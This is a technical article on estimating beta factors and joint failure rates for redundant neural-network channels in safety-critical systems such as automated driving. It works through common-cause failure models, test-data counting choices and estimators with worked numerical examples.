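# Estimating Beta Factors and Coincident-Failure Probabilities for Redundant Neural Networks from Test Data

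## Redundant learned channels and the beta factor

Redundancy is the use of more than one means to perform the same function, so that the function continues when one fails. Designers of reactors, aircraft and railway signals have relied on it for decades. Developers of automated vehicles, among others, now apply it to neural networks by running two or more trained models in parallel on the same task, so that one can compensate for another's errors. The benefit depends on how often the models fail together.

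Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and brakes if either detector reports a person. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. If the detectors always miss the same pedestrians, both miss 1 in 100, and the second detector adds nothing. Most real pairs fall between these two figures, and the joint failure probability and the beta factor are two ways of stating where a pair falls.

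The probability that both channels fail together can be lower than 1 in 10,000, the value under independence. Two detectors with opposite weaknesses, one poor at night and the other in glare, could fail together less often than independent detectors would. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives a mechanical example of this negative dependence, in which two machines shake or heat each other, so when one stops for repair, the other runs with less vibration or heat. Rausand adds that positive dependence is usually the relevant kind. It is also the safer assumption for two models built for the same task.

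### Channels, demands and votes

Engineers call each of the parallel paths a channel. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines a channel as an element or group of elements that independently implements a safety function. A learned channel is one whose behaviour comes from a trained model. It usually also includes a sensor and a computer, which can fail as ordinary hardware does.

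A demand is one occasion on which the safety function is needed, here one encounter with a pedestrian. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a channel, or the whole system, fails on a randomly drawn demand. For each detector in the example, this probability is p = 0.01.

A voting rule turns the channels' outputs into one action. The shorthand MooN ("M out of N") means that the system works as long as at least M of its N channels work. The two-detector car is a 1oo2 system. A 2oo3 system has three channels and fails when two or more of them fail. With independent detectors at p = 0.01, it fails on about 3 demands in 10,000, three times as often as the 1oo2 car. Designers accept this because the 2oo3 car brakes for a false alarm only if two detectors agree, while the 1oo2 car brakes for a false alarm from either detector.

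All of this arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently, and common-cause failures violate that assumption. IEC 61508 defines a common-cause failure as the result of one or more events that make two or more separate channels fail concurrently, so that the system fails. Other industries define it differently, and Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that almost five decades of analysis have not produced a generally accepted definition. They split the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items did. For example, if solids plug a pipe tap shared by two pressure sensors, neither can measure the pressure. The solids are the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Their list of typical coupling factors includes the same design, software, maintenance staff and location.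 For two neural networks, the list would also include the same training images and labelling rules.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of common-cause failure adds one parameter, the beta factor β. The model divides a channel's failure probability p into a common part, βp, from causes that make every channel fail at once, and an independent part, (1 − β)p, from causes that affect only that channel. β is therefore the fraction of a channel's failures that are common-cause failures.

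For a 1oo2 pair with equal p, the joint failure probability is then approximately

p_AB ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second is the probability that two unrelated failures occur on the same demand. The formula is approximate because it neglects the overlap between the two terms, which is tiny when p is small. For 2oo3, the second term is multiplied by 3 because there are three pairs of channels. With p = 0.01, the numbers of missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters are as follows:

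| β | Common part | 1oo2 total | 2oo3 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| 20% | 20 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A beta of only 1% doubles the joint misses of the 1oo2 car. The common part exceeds the independent part once β exceeds roughly p, so the better the individual channels are, the smaller the beta at which common failures dominate. The model also limits the gain from redundancy to a factor of about 1/β. With β at 5%, a second detector cannot cut the misses more than twentyfold, however good both detectors become. The common part is the same in both architectures, so changing the vote does not reduce it.

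The hardware version of the formula depends on time because a dangerous fault in a valve or relay can go unnoticed until the next inspection, so the probability that the device is already broken grows in the meantime. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand for a 1oo2 pair as [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the interval between tests. The divisors 3 and 2 come from averaging over that interval. The split by β is the same as before.

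The beta-factor model assumes that each failure affects either one channel or all of them, as Rausand points out, which is a limitation when there are more than two channels. Suppose a 2oo3 system has two camera networks trained on the same images and one radar network. The likely joint failure is of the two camera networks alone, which is enough to defeat the vote, but the model has no term for it. Pairwise dependence also does not determine how many components fail together in a larger group. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, calibrated six common-cause models to the same pairwise beta of 5% and applied them to systems of 30 components. The mean number of components lost at the first failure ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 across the models. At a pairwise beta of 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15.

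Because the model holds p constant, lowering β automatically raises the independent part. Removing a shared cause should lower p as well, and Rausand also complains that analysts often forget to correct for this.

### Where hardware betas come from

Karl Fleming introduced the model in the American nuclear industry in 1974 or 1975 (accounts differ). His example was a pair of diesel generators, at least one of which had to run. He took a total failure rate of 0.001 per hour and a beta of 0.133 from operating records. These give 0.000133 common-cause failures and 0.000867 independent failures per hour. The first beta was therefore an empirical fraction, since the generator failures were on record and could be classified as common-cause or independent.

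Most industries have no such file and use checklists instead. Humphreys published one in 1987 that grades eight aspects of a design and its operation, such as separation, similarity and training. The worst grade on all eight gives a beta of 0.30, and the best gives 0.001. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a better-known list of 37 questions, such as whether the channels are on separate circuit boards and whether their signal cables follow separate routes. Each "yes" earns points set in advance by engineering judgement, and the total converts to a beta between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements (such as valves and brakes). Lagos and Ávila put generic values at about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance.

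These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Rausand and Lundteigen note that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained. Field data, where available, can give betas well outside the usual range. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures with the operating staff. They suggest betas of 11% to 20% for seven equipment groups, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. Each value is based on 44 to 279 dangerous failures, and the installations differed widely, with some having no common-cause events for certain equipment.

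The railway manufacturer Alstom has the opposite complaint. According to Govardhan Rao, it found the betas from the IEC checklist too conservative, high enough to require extra safety measures that the actual risk may not justify. Hauge and colleagues have stronger evidence because they counted failures, whereas Alstom uses the checklist because it lacks the failure records that would show whether the checklist is too strict. Both may still be right about their own equipment, in which case a beta that holds for one industry is a poor guide to another.

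That is a warning for anyone who wants to use a hardware beta for a pair of neural networks. The checklist has not kept up with newer technology, and Govardhan Rao lists artificial intelligence among its omissions. IEC's title for the annex also restricts the method to "hardware-related common cause failures". Two copies of the same network on separate boards, in separate cabinets, with separately routed cables, earn full credit for separation, but if one copy misses a pedestrian in a given image, so does the other. The scale also stops at 10%, so even a design that earned no points would get a beta of 10% or less.

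### What changes when the channel is a trained network

A relay fails because of events such as corrosion or miswiring by a technician. A trained network with frozen weights does not wear out. Run normally, it returns the same output each time it receives the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong on a particular image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the behaviour of a convolutional network that detects signs as deterministic and systematic. The worst case is a consistent failure over a whole sequence of inputs, which rerunning the network on the same inputs would not correct.

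Such a network can still have a failure probability, because which input comes next is random. The same work models this probability as the limiting relative frequency of incorrect responses to random inputs, so it depends on how those inputs are distributed. Software engineers call the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in use its operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits the idea to Musa's 1993 work. An operational profile must include how often each demand occurs, so a list of the conditions a vehicle must handle is not enough.

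*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) puts the definition as an integral. Let F(x) equal 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 if it does not, and let OP(x) be the probability density of x under the operational profile. Then

p = ∫ F(x) · OP(x) dx

The authors present this as an extension of the older probability of failure on demand. F belongs to the network and OP belongs to the world in which the network runs, and p needs both. If inputs arrive independently of one another, the failures behave like tosses of a biased coin, which is what allows ordinary statistics to work on a deterministic program. (Successive frames of a video plainly do not arrive independently.)

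Suppose the first detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5.5% at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is the 1% used in the example. In a fleet with 30% of its encounters at night, the same network has a miss rate of 2%. The same effect occurs in language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user with 90% of their work like the first test and 10% like the second would see about 87% of answers right, and with the proportions reversed, about 59%. The evaluators chose these mixes for illustration and did not measure them from real users. The gap between the two scores was measured, though, so any "failure rate" for that model has to specify the mix of tasks.

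The joint failure probability of two networks has the same form:

p_AB = ∫ F_A(x) · F_B(x) · OP(x) dx

The product F_A(x) · F_B(x) equals 1 only on inputs where both networks fail, so p_AB is the probability, under the operational profile, that an input falls in both networks' error sets. For two copies of one network on identical inputs, F_A and F_B are the same function, so the overlap is the whole error set, p_AB equals p_A, and the beta factor β is 1. The second copy gives no protection against the network's own errors. It still protects against hardware faults such as a dead computer or a loose cable, and an ordinary hardware beta can describe that protection. Two cameras mounted close together would supply slightly different images, so the copies might disagree on borderline cases, but it would be rash to rely on this for much protection.

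For two different networks, β can lie anywhere in its range, and the design documents do not determine it. Designers try to reduce it by using dissimilar sensors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says this often reduces the influence of common factors on performance shortfalls but cannot eliminate it entirely. An invented but realistic example in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) suggests why. Two sensors of different types each have their own perception algorithm. The first is sensitive to occlusion and object size, the second to traffic density and distance. These weaknesses are different, but a child half hidden behind a parked van, far down a crowded street, combines all four conditions. How often both channels miss the child therefore depends on how often the car drives through such streets.

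## What counts as a coincident failure

A coincident failure, or joint failure, occurs when two or more channels fail on the same demand, whatever the causes. To count such failures in test data, an engineer has to decide which errors are failures and how close together two errors must be to count as one joint failure. These decisions can change the result severalfold. Some of them follow from the voting rule, which determines which combinations of errors reach the brakes.

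### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

Two channels make identical errors when they give the same wrong answer, and non-identical errors when they give different wrong answers. Suppose two networks read a 30 km/h speed-limit sign. If both read 80, the errors are identical. If one reads 80 and the other 50, they are non-identical. A comparator passes on an output only if both channels agree, so it would accept the two 80s and raise an alarm at the 80 and the 50. Behind a comparator, only identical errors pass unnoticed. (In a vehicle that cannot stop safely, the alarm may itself be a failure.)

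Both networks in a 1oo2 detector can miss the same object even if they give different wrong answers. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart with a network that labels the objects in front of it. When shown a panel with a picture of the back of a car, the network often labelled the panel a bed. If a second network had labelled it a fridge, the answers would have differed, but neither network would have reported a vehicle.

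Suppose two networks, A and B, classify 10,000 images. Both are right on 9,840, only A is wrong on 60, only B is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 40. If they chose the same wrong label on 25 of those 40, the joint failure rate is 0.40% when any two errors count, and 0.25% behind a comparator, where only matching errors count. In a 2oo3 system, two identical errors outvote the correct channel, whereas two different errors leave no majority. The distinction disappears for yes/no questions, because two wrong channels must give the same answer.

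Numerical outputs count as "identical" if they agree within some tolerance. If a pedestrian is 20 m away and the channels report 31 m and 33 m, a comparator with a tolerance of 3 m accepts the pair and one with a tolerance of 1 m rejects it. A tighter tolerance catches more joint errors but raises more alarms over harmless differences.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A detector can miss a real object or report one that is not there. The 1oo2 car brakes when either detector reports an object, so it fails to brake for a real object only if both miss it. A car that brakes only when both detectors report an object fails to brake if either one misses it, and brakes needlessly only if both give a false alarm. A joint failure rate that pools misses with false alarms therefore does not measure how often either car fails to brake or brakes needlessly.

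Most analyses of driving give misses priority over false alarms. The Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues that false alarms make the ride uncomfortable but cause no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates that at 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of hard braking leads to a severe collision only if the next car follows within 20 m. Some drivers do follow that closely, so joint false alarms are worth counting separately even where they matter less than joint misses.

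Both papers also exclude errors that would not change what the car does. Oboril and colleagues count a miss when the perceived distance to the car ahead is greater than the required safety distance but the real distance is smaller. An undetected car counts as infinitely far away. Suppose the required distance is 40 m and the real distance is 35 m. If channel A reports 42 m and channel B reports nothing, both miss, and this is a joint failure even though their errors are very different. If A reports 39 m instead, it is still wrong, but this is not a miss because the car would react correctly.

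### Matching boxes and counting objects

An object detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, so a scoring program must first match the boxes to the real objects. It usually does this by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box commonly counts as a detection if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

If a pedestrian's true box is 60 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 40/80 = 0.5 and the prediction just passes. At 25 pixels the IoU is 35/85 = 0.41, and the program records both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that large position errors can count twice in this way. If both detectors are 25 pixels off, the program records a joint miss, although a car that brakes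 when either detector reports a pedestrian might well have braked.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use two measures that originated with image classifiers. Let S be the set of test images, and let E_A and E_B be the images on which A and B make an error. Then coverage (Cov) and certainty (Cer) are

Cov = 1 − |E_A ∩ E_B| / |S|

Cer = 1 − |E_A ∪ E_B| / |S|

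Cov is the share of images on which at least one channel is right, and Cer is the share on which both are right. In the 10,000-image example, Cov is 0.996 and Cer is 0.984. The joint error rate, also called the double fault, is 1 − Cov.

These definitions work badly for images with several objects. Nagao and Machida give the example of a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Neither detector has a perfect image, so the image counts as a joint error and contributes nothing to Cov or Cer. Their object-level versions, Cov_OD and Cer_OD, give it 2/3 and 1/3. For each image x, let O(x) contain all the real objects and all the false alarms from either detector. Then

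Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of |E_A(x) ∩ E_B(x)| / |O(x)|

where E_A(x) now contains A's misses and false alarms in that image. Cer_OD uses the union instead of the intersection. An image in which O(x) is empty contributes no error.

Nagao and Machida tested both versions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with five cameras on one car and 2,000 images per camera. A single detector (YOLOv8n on the centre camera) had a Cov of 0.689 and a Cov_OD of 0.806. They then added either a second camera 30 cm to the left or a second model, RT-DETR, on the same camera:

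| System | Cov | Cov_OD | Cer | Cer_OD | Joint error by image | Joint error by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, one model | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.655 | 0.767 | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| One camera, two models | 0.710 | 0.904 | 0.584 | 0.725 | 29.0% | 9.6% |

For the two models, the joint error rate is three times as high when errors are counted by image as when they are counted by object. The second camera does slightly better than the second model by image, but clearly worse by object.

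They then tested all 21 pairs of the seven models. The object-level joint error rate ranged from 7.1% for FCOS with SSD to 15.8% for SSD with YOLOv5n. Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs with different architectures cover more of each other's errors, and the three all-YOLO pairs did have high rates, from 14.5% to 15.6%. But SSD has a different architecture from the YOLO models, and its three pairings with them were no better, at 14.2% to 15.8%. All the images come from one simulated town, so the exact figures may not hold on real roads.

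Cov_OD also has some odd properties for a safety measure. It averages over images, so an image with one pedestrian counts as much as an image with twenty. False alarms can also raise it. If both detectors miss the only pedestrian in an image, the joint error share for that image is 1/1. If B also reports nine objects that do not exist, the share drops to 1/10 and Cov_OD rises.

Nagao and Machida treat Cov_OD as the upper limit on reliability under any vote, and Cer_OD as the lower limit. The upper limit assumes that when only one detector reports an object, the system keeps every correct detection and discards every false alarm. A simple vote between two detectors cannot do both. For the 1oo2 car, it is better to count only the real pedestrians that both detectors miss.

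### Frames, encounters and time windows

An object-level count still treats every frame as a new event, although the same pedestrian stays in a car's view for seconds. Weast asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. Oboril and colleagues compare two cases of 1,000 frames each, one with a single miss that lasts 500 frames and the other with 100 misses of 5 frames each. Both have a miss rate of 50% per frame, but the danger is very different. When they tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings, they found 17 frames with severe misses, which came from only 3 events.

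The length of a miss often matters more than the number of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%, while the length of the undetected intervals had a much larger effect.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracker, which remembers earlier detections, loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Their detector made hazardous misses in about 23% of frames. If misses were independent between frames, the probability of missing the vehicle in all 14 frames of a given run would be about one in a billion. If each miss lasted for the whole approach, about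 23% of approaches would end in a crash. The per-frame rate cannot distinguish these cases, so Salvi and colleagues assumed that every hazardous miss causes a crash, which is cautious but very pessimistic.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, explain why no single conversion from frames to sequences works for all errors. They suggest that position errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a car's reflective paint will recur for as long as the car is in view. Two channels that are both prone to errors from such paint may fail in different frames of the same encounter.

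It therefore makes sense to count encounters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a road hazard as a temporary event, such as a car braking ahead, that the perception system detects on time, detects late or overlooks. When we count encounters, two channels fail together if both overlook the same hazard.

The following invented sequence shows how much the unit matters. Pedestrians P and Q are both visible in all ten frames, and there are no false alarms:

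| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | P | P | P | P | – | – | – | Q | – | – |
| B misses | Q | Q | P | P | P | P | – | – | – | – |

Suppose the car can tolerate up to three consecutive missed frames, so that four in a row are a failure for that pedestrian. The same data then give four joint failure rates:

| Counting unit | Joint failures | Rate |
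|---|---|---|
| Frame in which both detectors make any error | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Pedestrian in a frame, missed by both | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Encounter, each detector judged separately | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Encounter, detections merged in each frame | 0 of 2 | 0% |

In frames 1 and 2, the detectors miss different people, which counts as a joint error only if the unit is the whole image. The difference between the two encounter rates depends on where the vote takes place. If each detector feeds its own tracker and braking logic, both channels lose P for four frames, and both fail. If the car merges the detections before tracking, P is missing only in frames 3 and 4, a gap short enough to tolerate. The count therefore has to follow the car's actual design.

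A similar question arises when engineers combine failure rates per hour. Weast takes two independent sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and multiplies the rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. He describes this as both failing at exactly the same time, but the multiplication implies a window of one hour. For independent, momentary failures with rates λ_A and λ_B, the rate of joint failures within a short window of length w is roughly

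λ_AB ≈ λ_A λ_B w

With a window of one second instead of one hour, the formula gives one joint failure in 360 billion hours. A suitable window is about as long as the car can safely go without a correct report, which depends on its speed and on how well its tracker retains objects. The formula also assumes that the failures are independent, which a joint test is supposed to check.

### Learned controllers

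Unlike pedestrian detection, steering has no single correct output. If an obstacle is in the middle of the road, one controller may steer left and another right, and both may be safe. Averaging their commands could steer the car straight into the obstacle.

Researchers define a controller's failure by what happens to the system it controls. In one task, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) counts a run as a failure once a deflection angle exceeds a safety margin of 30 degrees. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses closed-loop analysis to determine which outputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network are safe. In a closed loop, each command changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the network's next input.

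*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) counts safety violations over 50 trials. A controller on its own violated the safety limits in 46% of trials. With a learned filter that could override it, the rate was 22% for one filter and 2% for another. That is 11 violations and 1 violation, but the percentages don't show whether the second filter's violation came from the same starting conditions as any of the first filter's 11.

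Errors in a controller's neural network are a poor proxy for failures of the whole system. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examined TaxiNet, a vision network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the runway centreline, and found that neither the network's prediction error nor the variance among an ensemble of networks reliably indicated system failures.

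Pairing the outcomes of two controllers is harder than pairing detections. An engineer can run two detectors on the same recording, but a controller's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose controllers A and B each drive the same simulated route from the same start, and after three seconds A brakes for a van while B does not. From then on, the two cars are in different places. If both crash after eight seconds, the logs appear to show a coincident failure, but A may have hit a cyclist whom B had already passed.

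Engineers can instead have B calculate commands that the car does not carry out while A drives. Both controllers then receive the same inputs, but only in situations that A's driving produces, and the test does not show where B's commands would have led. Engineers can also pair whole runs by their starting conditions and count the starts from which both controllers crash when each drives alone. This gives a valid joint failure rate, but not the failure rate of a car that switches between them.

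*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an example of such switching, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable backup takes over when a more capable but unverified controller approaches an unsafe region. The backup may take over when the car is already too fast and too close to an obstacle, a situation it would never have created itself. Switching can also let the car survive a route on which each controller alone would crash, if A drives past the place where B fails and B takes over before the place where A fails.

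The direct way to measure failures of the combined system is to run it with its switching logic and count the runs that break the safety margin. Comparing it with either controller alone from the same starting state requires a repeatable simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues could not repeat a run exactly, even with the same software, because timing in their golf-cart simulator varied from test to test.

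## From joint test errors to a beta factor

Once engineers have decided what counts as a coincident failure, they can sort the results of a joint test into a two-by-two table. For the two networks and 10,000 images of the previous section, the table is as follows:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,840 | 60 | 9,900 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

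Treat each image as one demand and any wrong answer as a failure. Each channel fails on 100 images, so p_A = p_B = 0.01, and both fail on 40, so p_AB = 0.004. If the failures were independent, p_AB would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one image in 10,000. The observed count is 40 times that. (All of these figures have a margin of error, because another 10,000 images would give different counts.)

The conditional co-failure probability, the fraction of A's failures on which B also fails, is 40/100 = 0.40. A 1oo2 pair therefore fails on 40 images, while each network alone fails on 100, so redundancy reduces failures by a factor of 2.5. If the networks failed independently, the factor would be 100.

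### Correlation and joint failure

The error correlation φ is the Pearson correlation between the failure indicators F_A and F_B, which are 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

The mean of F_A is p_A. Since F_A is always 0 or 1, its square equals itself, so its variance is p_A − p_A² and its standard deviation is σ_A = √(p_A(1 − p_A)). The mean of the product F_A · F_B is p_AB, so the covariance is p_AB − p_A p_B. Therefore

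φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / (σ_A σ_B)

and, rearranged,

p_AB = p_A p_B + φ σ_A σ_B

The first term is the joint failure probability under independence, and the second is the excess over it. In the example, both standard deviations are √(0.01 × 0.99), so their product is 0.0099 and φ = 0.0039/0.0099 ≈ 0.394.

This equation is an identity and holds for any two channels. The beta-factor model, by contrast, makes an assumption about causes. For channels with equal p, setting the two expressions for p_AB equal gives

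p² + φp(1 − p) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

Dividing by p and solving for φ gives

φ = β × [1 − (2 − β)p] / (1 − p)

When p is small, the terms containing p have little effect, so β ≈ φ. They differ by roughly β(1 − β)p, which is at most about a quarter of p. In the example, the equation gives β ≈ 0.396, between the correlation of 0.394 and the conditional probability of 0.400. The three figures differ more when channels fail often. With p = 0.3 and φ = 0.40, B would fail on 58% of the inputs on which A fails.

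A beta obtained this way is a fitted number because nobody has traced the 40 joint errors to their causes, whereas Fleming could trace his generator failures. With β = 0.396, the model attributes 39.6 of the errors to common causes and 0.4 to chance, regardless of their actual causes. The model also gives no valid β for channels with opposite weaknesses, because their φ is negative and β would have to be negative too.

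### The counting estimator

Reliability engineers often estimate beta directly from counts, without the correlation. Naseri and Zio, in *Dependent Failures*, give the following estimator for two standby components that are always tested together:

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of tests in which only one component failed, and n₂ is the number in which both did. If there are N₂ joint tests, the probability of a double failure is n₂/N₂. The tests contain 2N₂ component demands and n₁ + 2n₂ component failures, so the failure probability of one component is (n₁ + 2n₂)/(2N₂). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the formula.

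In the example, n₁ = 120 and n₂ = 40, so β = 80/200 = 0.40. For equal channels, β is the conditional co-failure probability. This estimate is slightly higher than the fitted 0.396 because it counts every double failure as a common-cause failure, including those that happen by chance.

The formula is wrong for staggered tests, in which engineers try one component and test the other only if the first fails. A staggered test can reveal a double failure but only one of the two possible single failures, so it finds half as many single failures for each double one. The estimator then becomes n₂/(n₁ + n₂). American nuclear plants test their emergency diesel generators this way, as Degonish (2026) explains in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*. The records he used contain about 145 single failures to start and one double failure. The estimated share of a generator's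 failures that are shared is 0.68% with the staggered formula, compared with 1.36% if the counts are treated as joint test results.

The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks. To save labour, a developer might run B only on the 100 images that A got wrong and find 60 single failures and 40 double failures. The staggered formula gives the correct 40/100 = 0.40, while the joint-test formula gives 80/140 = 0.57.

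### Why a small correlation still matters

For equal channels with small p, 1 − p is close to 1 and the identity simplifies to

p_AB ≈ φp + p²

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use this formula to ask how much a second network helps. As with β in the first section, the correlation term dominates once p is well below φ, and the gain from the second channel, p/p_AB ≈ 1/(φ + p), can never exceed 1/φ. Even a correlation of only 0.01 limits it to about 100:

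| p for each channel | Gain if independent | Gain if φ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 |

Suppose the target is one joint failure in 100 million demands. Two channels that fail independently meet it if each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures have a correlation of φ = 0.01, each may fail only about once in a million demands. Gottschalk and colleagues say that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly.

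The correlations they measured were far higher. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR10). When both networks learned from the same images, φ was about 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered φ to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

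Accuracy also fell, from about 91% to 90% for letters and from 72% to 66% for photographs. With these figures, the identity gives a joint failure probability of about 6.5% for letters with either training method, but for photographs it rises from about 22% to 26%. The less correlated pair of photograph classifiers was therefore the worse pair for a 1oo2 system. A lower φ is not evidence of fewer joint failures unless p stays the same. These networks are much less accurate than a modern pedestrian detector, so their values of φ may not carry over to one.

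### Channels with unequal failure rates

So far both channels have had the same p. Suppose instead that A is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images, B is wrong on 500, and both are wrong on 80. The probability that B fails given that A fails is 80/100 = 0.80, but the probability that A fails given that B fails is 80/500 = 0.16. Anyone who quotes a conditional co-failure probability for this pair therefore has to say which channel's failure it is conditioned on.

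The counting estimator combines the two into a single beta. Exactly one channel fails on 20 + 420 = 440 images, so β = 160/600 = 0.27. Multiplying β by A's failure probability predicts 27 common failures in the test, but there were 80 joint failures. Multiplying it by B's predicts 133, which is impossible because A failed only 100 times.

φ is also hard to read here. Its value is 0.35, which sounds moderate. But with failure rates of 1% and 5%, φ cannot exceed 0.44, the value it takes when B fails on every image that A gets wrong. At that point B adds nothing to A in a 1oo2 system. An engineer who assumed that the scale ran to 1 would think this pair much more independent than it is.

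The gain from redundancy also depends on which channel is the baseline. Adding B to A reduces failures from 100 to 80, while adding A to B reduces them from 500 to 80. When the channels are unequal, it is safer to report p_A, p_B and p_AB instead of beta.

### Three or more channels

Suppose a third network, C, takes the same test as the original pair. It also fails on 100 images, and each pair of networks fails together on 40. All three two-by-two tables are now identical to the one at the start of this section. Yet the number of images on which all three networks fail could be anything from 0 to 40:

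| All three fail | Exactly two fail | Exactly one fails | 1oo3 failures | 2oo3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| 20 | 60 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 0 | 180 | 40 | 40 |

If any two wrong answers defeat the vote, the 2oo3 system in the first row fails on 120 images, more than any of its channels does alone. In the last row, it fails on only 40. The beta-factor model always predicts a result close to the last row, because it assumes that a common cause affects every channel.

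The alpha-factor model removes that assumption by giving each number of simultaneous failures its own parameter. Mosleh and Siu proposed it in 1987, according to O'Connor and Mosleh in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause Failure Events*. If n_k is the number of demands on which exactly k of the m channels fail, then

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

In the middle row, 200 images have at least one failure, so α₁ = 120/200 = 0.60, α₂ = 0.30 and α₃ = 0.10. An alpha is a fraction of failure events, whereas beta is a fraction of one channel's failures, so the two differ even with only two channels. In the original two-channel example, α₂ is 40/160 = 0.25, but β is 0.40.

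To turn alphas back into probabilities, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, use a formula that in the present notation reads

q_k = p × kα_k / [C(m − 1, k − 1) × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m)]

Here q_k is the probability that a particular group of k channels fails while the others work, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of such groups that include a given channel. For the middle row, the sum in the denominator is 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.5. This gives q₂ = 0.01 × 0.60/(2 × 1.5) = 0.002, or 20 images for each of the three pairs, as expected.

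The same gap appears when dependence is expressed as correlation. For three networks, Gottschalk and colleagues need φ for A and B, and also the correlation between the joint failure of A and B and the failure of C. If both correlations are 0.01, the third channel multiplies the gain by only 10, to about 1,000. Pairwise tables do not supply the second correlation.

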